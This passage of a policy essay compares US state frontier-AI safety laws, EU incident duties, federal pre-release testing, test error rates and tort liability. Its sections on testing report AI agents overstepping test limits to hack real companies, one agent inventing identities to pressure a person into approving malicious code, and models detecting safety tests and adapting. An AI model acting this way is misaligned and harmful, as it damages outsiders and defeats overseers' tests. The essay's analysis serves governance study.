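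Employees are an important source of information. SB 53 forbids developers to punish a *covered employee* for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. A covered employee is someone whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

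A dismissed covered employee who sues must show that reporting the problem was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Ohio's safe harbour bill requires the injured person to meet that same high standard of proof. But California's special protection for whistleblowers is narrow, so an engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

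Penalties give the company a reason to cooperate. Only the attorney general can sue for them, and they depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum fine would cost even the smallest less than 0.2% of its revenue. The EU could fine a company of that size up to €15 million for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. Bad publicity or a lawsuit would probably worry an American developer more than the state's fine.

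The last part is a power to restrict or withdraw a product. SB 53 lets California fine a company for breaking its safety promises, but it doesn't give any official or court the power to restrict the model or order the company to stop offering it.

### Three state laws compared

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The two later laws borrow heavily from California's:

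| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final version signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
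| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |

Accounts of New York's coverage differ. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that New York covers only models with computing costs above $100 million and sets the threshold for catastrophe at 100 people instead of 50. MultiState explains in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) that the cost condition came from the original Act, and that the final version adopted California's definition of covered models. The 100-person figure may also come from the earlier text. The amendments removed audits and whistleblower protection and lowered the fines.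 The fines in the table come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

New York's main addition is a regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes a new rule-making office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office could clarify vague duties without waiting for the legislature, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. Large developers will help fund New York's office.

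The 72-hour deadline in Illinois starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay its report until it has finished investigating. This matters most for hacking, where other companies may need to fix the same weakness within days.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before final passage, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. An auditor might still be lenient with a client. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking.

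The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material departures and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. This answers part of ARI's complaint, because someone other than the company will check whether it keeps the promises in its framework. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether those promises are adequate or whether a model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it carefully.

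From January 2027, Illinois will also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so the state will know which companies to monitor. The requirement differs from a licence in that no official assesses the model. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

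The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set. Some companies favour such coordination. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants states to pass similar laws first so that Congress can adopt them as a national standard. California and Illinois have prepared for a national standard by letting developers meet their state duties by following federal rules that are strict enough. Illinois accepts federal rules only if they also require independent audits.

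### Duties after sale in the EU

SB 53 mostly requires a company to report incidents it has discovered, so a company that never looks may have little to report. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to look for problems. Under Article 72, they must have a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical file they prepare before sale, and must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data from customers where relevant. The maker of a CV screener, for example, might ask employers each quarter how many men and women the system ranked highly, then compare the answers with the results of its original tests.

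Article 73 covers *serious incidents*. These include a death, serious harm to even one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the CV screener unlawfully rejected applicants because of their age, its maker might have to report that.

The maker must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened once it finds that the system caused or probably caused the harm. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone died, and two if it seriously disrupted infrastructure or caused widespread breaches of rights. It can send an incomplete report first. The maker must also investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the cause. The authority then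 has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing or recalling the product.

These duties will matter in practice once the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. The maker of a chatbot sold for medical diagnosis would mostly report injuries through the existing system for medical devices. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot would normally have neither set of duties.

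Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two cases that show how uncertain this duty is. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

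LawAI thinks legal doubt about what counts as a serious incident may partly explain the lack of reports. The Act's definition covers only incidents that lead to a listed harm, but a model that breaks into a computer may reveal a dangerous ability without causing any of those harms. LawAI would interpret the reporting duty more broadly, in line with its purpose, and give companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. Regulators have good reason to want reports of near misses, because the main advantage of monitoring is that someone can act on the first warning instead of waiting for harm.

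### A federal preview without a veto

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the US federal government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before their public release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Until then, his administration had mostly opposed regulating AI.

*White House convenes AI giants behind closed doors* (Gao, Yicai, 2026) describes the order's two main parts. First, federal departments would design classified tests to decide which models count as *covered frontier models*. The threshold depends on how good a model is at hacking, but the government keeps the details secret. Second, officials would write a voluntary framework that gives the government and selected "trusted partners" early access to those models. The order states that it does not authorise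 compulsory licensing or approval.

If officials discover on the twentieth day that a model can break into the control systems of power stations, they can warn the operators, who can start repairs before criminals get the model. They can also ask the developer to delay the release, but the order gives them no power to require it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a company faces no legally enforceable penalty for departing from the framework.

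Refusing voluntary testing may still be risky. In June the government used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, and the Cato Institute (2026) argues that voluntary testing has since become "a licensing system in disguise". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks companies cannot realistically refuse if the White House sees a threat to national security. A licensing statute would normally provide published standards and a way to appeal, which a company under pressure to join a secret scheme cannot rely on. The current arrangement therefore has some of the disadvantages of approval without giving the government a clear legal power to block a release.

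According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), the administration finished the framework by 3 August and discussed it with more than a dozen companies the next day. Gao reports that it covers only *closed models*, whose weights stay with the developer. It therefore leaves out models with public weights, which nobody can withdraw after release. These models should take priority over closed ones if the preview is meant to catch dangers that monitoring would find too late.

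Few outsiders could judge the framework, because the White House showed it only to selected companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to ask for publication. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secret rules can favour large companies when only those companies have read them, and opponents of an "FDA for AI" warn that approval would also favour large companies.

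Later announcements continued to favour cooperation over regulation. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). The White House presented an accord with the industry the same day, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

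In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to report informally to a White House office. The centre is apparently CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, under a new name. The request raised concerns about its independence. A testing body is most useful when it can report dangers the government would rather not hear about, and informal White House supervision could make that harder.

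### When a report is alarming

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and publishes the result on the day of release. The company may have complied fully with SB 53 if its framework permits release with the safeguards it has installed. If the framework forbids release, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The public can use the model in either case. In Illinois, an auditor might report the breach of the framework months later.

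Supporters of disclosure can reply that publicity itself has consequences. Business customers may leave, investors may ask questions, and an injured person's lawyer may use the published framework to show what the company knew. Reports also give legislators a reason to act, and false ones expose a company to fines. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the regular updates and incident reports as a "continuous feedback loop". But the loop works only if someone responds to the reports, and a customer or a court may respond too slowly to stop a pathogen.

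Monitoring can be stronger than this. The European Commission can already restrict or recall a general-purpose model without having approved it first. An American state could let its attorney general ask a court to suspend a model for a few weeks when a report shows an urgent danger. A quick hearing would let the company challenge the evidence. Such powers would keep most of the benefits of early release, but they would fail if the developer had already published the weights, and they would come too late if the first misuse caused a catastrophe.

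Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 but call it a first step. They want California to go further, with more capable evaluators, fuller reports of serious incidents and preparation for AI that can fully automate AI research.

Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary contains very few incidents, legislators will have to find out whether little went wrong or the narrow definition of an incident excluded problems that occurred.

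## Can tests before release find the danger?

A regulator that rules on a system before release has to rely on tests, because the public hasn't used it yet. If the tests separate dangerous systems from safe ones, approval can prevent harm that monitoring would only detect. If they don't, approval lets dangerous systems through and delays safe ones.

### Two kinds of mistake

Examiners make a *false approval* when they clear a dangerous system, such as the medical chatbot that mishandles jaw pain, and a *false refusal* when they block a safe one. The *false approval rate* is the share of dangerous systems that they clear, and the *false refusal rate* is the share of safe systems that they block.

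Suppose developers submit 100 models, five of them dangerous, and the tests misclassify 20% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. The examiners stop four of the dangerous models and approve one. They also block 19 of the 95 safe models, so only four of their 23 refusals are correct. False refusals far outnumber false approvals because most of the models are safe. The tests still reduce the share of dangerous models from 5% of those submitted to about 1.3% of those approved, or one in 77.

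Examiners can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. These invented figures show how:

| How the examiners decide | False approval rate | False refusal rate | Dangerous models cleared, out of 5 | Safe models blocked, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient pass mark | 40% | 5% | 2 | About 5 |
| Middling pass mark | 20% | 20% | 1 | 19 |
| Strict pass mark | 10% | 40% | 0.5 on average | 38 |
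| Lottery that refuses one model in five | 80% | 20% | 4 on average | 19 on average |

The lottery blocks as many safe models as the middling pass mark but stops only one dangerous model instead of four. Any lottery's two error rates add up to 100%, whatever share of models it refuses. A test is informative only if its error rates add up to less than 100%. A better test can lower both rates at once, which a stricter pass mark can't do.

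A company whose model is refused can ask for another test. Suppose all 23 refused models go through a second round unchanged, with the same error rates and with mistakes independent of those in the first. About 15 of the 19 safe models pass, but so do 0.8 of the four dangerous ones on average, which nearly doubles the number of dangerous models on the market. A regulator that allows retests therefore needs to know what the company changed between tests.

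### What tests of frontier models can show

It is easier to prove that a model can do something dangerous than that it can't. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer during a test has that ability, but one that fails may have had poor tools or too little time. If a model passes every task, the examiners still don't know the limits of its abilities.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a research group that evaluates frontier models, faced that problem before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could complete, and METR could not establish a limit. Based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting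 several weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is about the company's safety claims, reports that Anthropic's own best task-based tests of automated research have *saturated*, meaning that models score so highly that the tests no longer tell them apart.

Tests of *misalignment*, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend, are harder still, because the examiner has to predict what the model will do when it has a real opportunity to cause harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to do this by dividing the case for safety into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", and another is that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The report states its conclusions in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and accepts that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly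 as models grow.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, agreed in October that the risk was low in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

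Under a precautionary standard, an examiner with a veto would have reason to refuse a model on this verdict of "probably safe, but the evidence doesn't show it". If the evidence on misalignment is this weak for every frontier model, a strict examiner will refuse all 100 models in the example and a lenient one will clear them all. The tests would then be no better than chance at picking out the dangerous models, even if the experts' best guess about each model was usually right. Any reassurance from a model's weak abilities is also temporary, since developers are working to make their models more capable.

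METR's reviews of a different danger, AI that automates research, show a similar gap between the conclusion and the evidence. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR drew its conclusion partly from other evidence, including its own tests. For the August report, Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

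Late in 2026, OpenAI said its newer models can often detect when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). This makes the test results harder to trust.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further and questions whether anyone is ready to certify models against this danger. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or only better at the benchmarks. Many of the companies' safety claims are also too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra would therefore put more effort into producing evidence and publish as much of it as possible so that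 other scientists can judge it.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that even hacking and weapons abilities lack agreed evaluation methods. She examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, which would require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. Under strict approval, a model with unfinished tests would be refused. When tests are slow or inconclusive, the rule for unfinished tests may affect more decisions than the test results do.

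### When the test causes the harm

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The first case a company disclosed was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In the cases the other three companies reported, testers had meant to keep the models off the internet but had apparently set up the tests wrongly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. As is standard in such tests, they had also left out the safeguards against hacking that released models have. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

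Anthropic had trouble finding these incidents even in its own records. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. That incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. The company learned of the January incident only in August, so a regulator relying on its reports would not have known about the incident for seven months.

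The security firm Irregular ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models reached systems outside the test environment. Google's Gemini entered three companies' servers in May but reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Meta's model exploited a security flaw in another company's service, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*.

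Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident during its tests. It had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. OpenAI models also took unauthorised action on the internet during AISI's tests. Ortutay reports that in one case an AI agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code.

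AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and paused its riskiest cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October AISI had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised its test design, which allowed it to resume most of the work.

A check at release would have come too late here, which strengthens the case for requiring a licence to develop a model. The January incident involved an unfinished model, and in the British case government testers ran the tests, so the rules would have to cover testing, whoever does it. A regulator would also have to balance realism against safety, because a model cut off from the internet can't hurt outsiders but may not show what it would do with a connection.

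No one can tell from these incidents how often released models misbehave. OpenAI and AISI both pointed out that the British tests ran with weaker safeguards than ordinary users would meet. Tests under those conditions are more relevant to an examiner worried about stolen weights, because a thief can try to remove the safeguards.

If Mythos 5 had a 21% chance of misbehaving in each of the British runs, an examiner who ran the test once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Ten runs would have reduced that chance to about 10%. The false approval rate therefore depends partly on how much testing the regulator can do.

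### What drug trials miss

Drug tests are much better than AI tests, yet regulators still learn a lot about drugs after approval. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none suffers liver failure. The true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (the usual upper limit at 95% confidence), so a million patients could include 1,000 cases. Trials can also miss side effects that take years to appear.

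*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of how treatments tested on rodents later fared in people, cites evidence that about a third of the novel medicines approved between 2001 and 2010 needed significant safety action afterwards. The most common action was a new *boxed warning*, the FDA's most prominent safety notice. The review also cites an earlier study, which estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of acquiring such a warning or leaving the market over 25 years. Half of the new warnings appeared within seven years of the drug's introduction.

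*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* gives a fuller breakdown for one group. It followed all 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market on earlier evidence than usual, between 2011 and 2020:

| FDA safety action after approval | Drugs affected, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Any action | 36 (69.2%) |
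| New warnings and precautions | 33 (63.5%) |
| New boxed warning | 6 (11.5%) |
| Public safety communication | 4 (7.7%) |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 2 (3.8%) |

Some drugs appear in several rows. The median time from approval to the first action was 2.2 years.

Most of the drugs stayed in use with new warnings, which suggests that the FDA still thought them worth having for some patients. It would therefore be wrong to call 69% of these approvals mistakes. The two withdrawals are closer to false approvals. The study covers only drugs that passed, so it can't show how many dangerous drugs the FDA kept out or how many good ones it refused.

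The comparison still gives AI regulators two reasons for caution. First, a new warning works well for medicines because a doctor can read it and change the dose, but a warning about a frontier model won't discourage a terrorist who wants to use it to make a pathogen. Second, faster reviews may be less accurate. According to the rodent review, drugs approved through accelerated routes are 3.5 times as likely to receive a boxed warning later. Patients with deadly cancers may reasonably accept that risk in return for earlier treatment, but a government that reviews frontier models in 30 days would accept a similar risk on behalf of people who may never use them.

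### Why an imperfect test may still be worth having

Supporters of approval reply that a test can miss many dangers and still be useful. Even the lenient examiners in the example stop three of the five dangerous models. The poisonous medicine of 1937 would have failed a very simple test. A frontier model that gave a novice workable instructions for making a dangerous virus might fail just as clearly, and examiners could refuse to approve it without first resolving the scientific questions about misalignment.

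They also expect developers to submit better applications if the regulator can refuse them, as Carpenter and Ezell argue. Suppose developers find and repair two of the five dangerous models before applying. With both error rates still at 20%, the examiners now clear an average of 0.6 dangerous models instead of one, although the tests are no better. The examiners also see better evidence for every model. The regulator's record of refusals would not include the two repaired models, so it can understate the value of the examination.

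METR's work with Anthropic suggests that outside reviewers can improve a company's evidence even without a veto. METR found faults in the February report on automated research, including the miscounted survey answer, and expected the company to correct the public version. It later got much more private data for the August report. A regulator that could refuse approval would be in a stronger position to insist on better evidence.

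But a regulator's power to refuse approval also gives developers more reason to game a flawed test. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them well without making it safer, which is Cotra's worry about alignment benchmarks. Examiners can reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret and changing them often, though companies then know less about what to prepare for. Approval can also make people less careful. If a hospital skips its own checks because the regulator has approved a chatbot, a mistaken approval may do more harm than releasing the chatbot without approval.

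Reviews can also be slow. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared roughly ten and twelve weeks after it, when the models it covered were already in use. Under an approval rule, those weeks would have delayed release. An examiner with better access and more staff could work faster, but hurried reviews would probably miss more.

### How accurate would the tests have to be?

With the middling pass mark, examiners wrongly hold up 19 safe models while stopping four dangerous ones, or nearly five safe models for each dangerous one. With the lenient pass mark, they hold up fewer than two for each dangerous one stopped. Judged on accuracy alone, approval is worthwhile only if stopping one dangerous model prevents more harm than that many needless refusals cause. The answer will differ between a model that could help cause a pandemic and one that screens CVs badly.

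The answer also depends on how many submitted models are dangerous, which nobody knows. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, the middling examiners will block about 250 safe models for each dangerous one they stop. So critics and supporters of approval can agree on how good a test is and still disagree about whether to use it.

Some results would nevertheless settle the factual part of the dispute. If examiners missed no more than one dangerous model in ten and blocked no more than one safe model in 20, they would block about one safe model for each dangerous model they stopped in the 100-model example. Critics could still object to the delay and expense of the tests, but they could hardly call them inaccurate. If the two error rates instead added up to nearly 100%, supporters would have to give up the claim that examiners can pick out dangerous models. They might still want to ban all models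 above some level of ability, but that different policy wouldn't require testing each model's safety.

Before a government gives anyone a veto, researchers could measure how often examiners approve dangerous models and refuse safe ones. They could build models with hidden dangers, mix them with ordinary models and ask examiners to find them without knowing how many there are. If the examiners caught all of 29 dangerous models, the researchers could be 95% confident that the false approval rate was below 10%, at least for dangers of that kind. They could be equally confident that it was below 5% if the examiners caught all of 59. To measure false refusals, the researchers could include older models that have been used for years without incident, which are the closest available substitute for models known to be safe.

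Organisers can plant only dangers that somebody has thought of, so real models may have faults that are harder to find. Organisers should report the results separately for each risk, because examiners might be good at detecting help with hacking but poor at detecting misalignment. A legislature could then require approval for hacking risks without claiming that a certificate also covers misalignment.

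## Does the threat of lawsuits make developers careful?

A safe harbour takes away some of an injured person's right to sue. If the fear of lawsuits was making developers careful, the public loses that care unless the verifier's standards replace it. If the fear had little effect, the public loses little, but developers also have little reason to want the protection. How much the public loses therefore depends on how strongly liability deters developers, which varies a great deal with the kind of harm.

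### When lawsuits work better than rules

A court can make a company pay for the harm it causes and let it decide how to prevent future accidents, while a regulator tells it in advance what to do. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1984), names four factors that determine which method controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what the system costs to run.

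Developers usually know more than regulators about their products' risks and the cost of reducing them, which is a reason to prefer liability. A company that must pay for accidents will compare the cost of each precaution with the harm it prevents, and no official needs to know either figure. For example, the maker of the medical chatbot knows better than any regulator what it would cost to test the product on vague descriptions of a heart attack. But the state may know more than developers about terrorists' attempts to make a pathogen, and nobody knows much about misalignment.

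The threat of lawsuits gives a company no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it can lose, and less reason to prevent damage it is unlikely to be sued for. Both limits favour regulation. A job applicant whom hiring software unfairly rejects may never find out. If someone deliberately started a pandemic, investigators might be unable to tell whether the attacker had used an AI model, let alone which one. Victims who do sue may lose for lack of evidence, since the developer holds the records. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, adds that even machine-learning experts would struggle to explain why some complex systems produced a particular output.

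Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts deal only with the accidents that happen, whereas a regulator has to examine careful and careless companies alike. But American tort litigation is an expensive way to compensate people, since only about half of the money reaches them.

Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents. In a working-paper version of the article, Shavell (1983) thought the state should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. A chatbot that gives bad advice to identifiable patients looks more like a source of ordinary accidents, and a model that could help start a pandemic looks more like a significant hazard.

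The state can also combine regulation with liability. A regulator makes mistakes because it lacks information, and liability is too weak when injurers escape suit or cannot pay. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell therefore found that using the two together is generally better than relying on either alone. That result counts against complete safe harbours. If a verifier's standard leaves out a precaution that the company knows about, the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to take it anyway.

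### When the damage exceeds what a company can lose

Economists call an injurer *judgment-proof* if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how an injurer's behaviour changes when its assets are smaller than the harm it may cause.

Suppose a developer could spend $200 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. The expected loss to society falls from $1 billion to $500 million, a saving of $500 million for $200 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But if the developer can lose only $10 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss falls from $10 million to $5 million, so it would be spending $200 million to save $5 million.

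The developer's decision changes with how much it can lose and how often victims win:

| The developer's position | Expected saving to the developer | Does the $200 million precaution pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Can lose $1 trillion; victims always win | $500 million | Yes |
| Can lose $400 billion; victims always win | $200 million | It breaks even |
| Can lose $10 billion; victims always win | $5 million | No |
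| Can lose $1 trillion; victims win one case in four | $125 million | No |

Some frontier developers belong to groups worth more than $400 billion, such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Liability might deter them from causing even very large harms, provided victims could prove their cases. But a group can put risky work into a subsidiary with few assets, and courts rarely make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

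These figures assume strict liability, under which the developer pays for a catastrophe even if it took the precaution. A negligence rule can deter a judgment-proof company more strongly, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts were certain to count the precaution as reasonable care, taking it would remove the developer's whole expected bill instead of half. The $10 billion developer would then save $10 million, and the break-even point would fall from $400 billion to $200 billion. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) also finds that the two rules create different incentives for injurers that cannot pay full damages. But negligence has this advantage only if courts know what counts as careful development, and they don't yet know this for frontier models.

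The calculation leaves out other reasons for care. Executives may fear prison or disgrace, and the pandemic would endanger them too. A company may also lose its customers after a disaster. These motives would mostly remain under a safe harbour, which only limits lawsuits.

Liability works much better for small harms. Suppose the medical chatbot injures 100 people a year, each of whom loses $500,000, for a total of $50 million. The company can easily pay that, and it could halve the injuries by spending $10 million on better tests. If every victim sues and wins, the tests save the company $25 million in compensation, so it will run them without being ordered to. If fewer than 40% of victims win compensation, the tests save less than $10 million and the company has no financial reason to run them.

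These examples show a problem with safe harbours, which are most attractive to companies where the public gives up the most deterrence in return. Complete immunity from claims over the $1 trillion catastrophe would be worth at most $10 million to the $10 billion developer, too little to persuade it to take a $200 million precaution. Immunity from the chatbot claims could be worth up to $50 million a year, which would pay for a lot of testing, but lawsuits were already an effective deterrent in that case.

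The harm in between is harder to classify. In testimony to US senators, the Institute for Law & AI said that existing liability law would work well in some respects but do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. A developer may be able to pay for the damage from a serious fraud or a moderately large cyberattack committed with its model, yet argue that the criminal alone was to blame.

### Charging companies for near misses

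In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, while they can still afford to. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from the dangerous features of advanced AI. They would also owe *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident shows that they took an *uninsurable risk*, meaning a risk of harm too large for any company or insurer to cover.

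The $10 billion developer could pay only $10 billion of the $1 trillion, so a 0.1% chance of catastrophe imposes an expected loss of $990 million that victims could never recover. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the same fault first causes a minor accident. A court could charge the developer $9.9 billion for that accident, on top of compensating the victim. The developer would then expect to pay an extra 10% of $9.9 billion, or $990 million, which equals the expected loss that victims of the catastrophe could not recover.

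If the $200 million precaution also halves the chance of the minor accident, it saves the developer $495 million in expected punitive damages and $5 million in ordinary liability. The total equals the $500 million that society saves and exceeds the cost of the precaution, so the developer now has a financial reason to take it.

The scheme works only if near misses are fairly common. If the chance of a minor accident is only 1%, the court would have to charge $99 billion, which the developer doesn't have. Taking the precaution would then save the developer only about $55 million, so it would again decline to do so. If the first accident is the catastrophe, the court has no earlier case in which to charge the developer anything.

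The jury would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. In this example the chance was 0.1%. If the jury believed it was 1%, the award should be ten times larger, and few experts could confidently say which figure was right. Weil can reply that regulators face the same ignorance when they decide whether to approve a model, and that courts at least have a real accident to study.

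The developer might also learn to prevent the minor accidents without reducing the larger risk, or hide them, since a report of one could cost it billions. Weil would therefore link each award to the overlap between the two risks, so that a developer pays most for accidents that safety measures against the larger risk would also have prevented, but this still requires someone to find out about the accident.

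American law limits the size of such awards too. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice, recklessness or similar misconduct, so a legislature would probably have to authorise them for a developer that was simply unlucky. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, though it allowed for higher ratios where an especially bad act causes little loss. At nine to one, a $1 million injury could bring only $9 million in punitive damages, compared with $9.9 billion in the example. In 2007 the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's awards would have to be based on the risk the developer took instead, and companies would certainly challenge that.

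The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what a near miss might look like. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR found that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. Under ordinary principles, a court could award Hugging Face the cost of its repairs. Under Weil's scheme, the court would also consider what such agents might have done to a hospital network or a power grid, and how likely that was when OpenAI ran the test. But Hugging Face would have to sue first, and a company that does business with AI developers might prefer not to.

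The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove a defect. A developer could not escape liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own, or use contracts to make smaller companies reimburse it.

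The bill would deter a $10 billion developer from causing a $2 billion disaster, which it could pay for. It would not change the developer's calculation for a $1 trillion disaster, which it could not pay for, and spending $200 million would still save it only $5 million. The bill's summary describes it as a powerful incentive to make models safe before release, but the new liability applies only above a damage threshold at which some developers could no longer pay in full, and it does not cover near misses.

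### Can compulsory insurance fill the gap?

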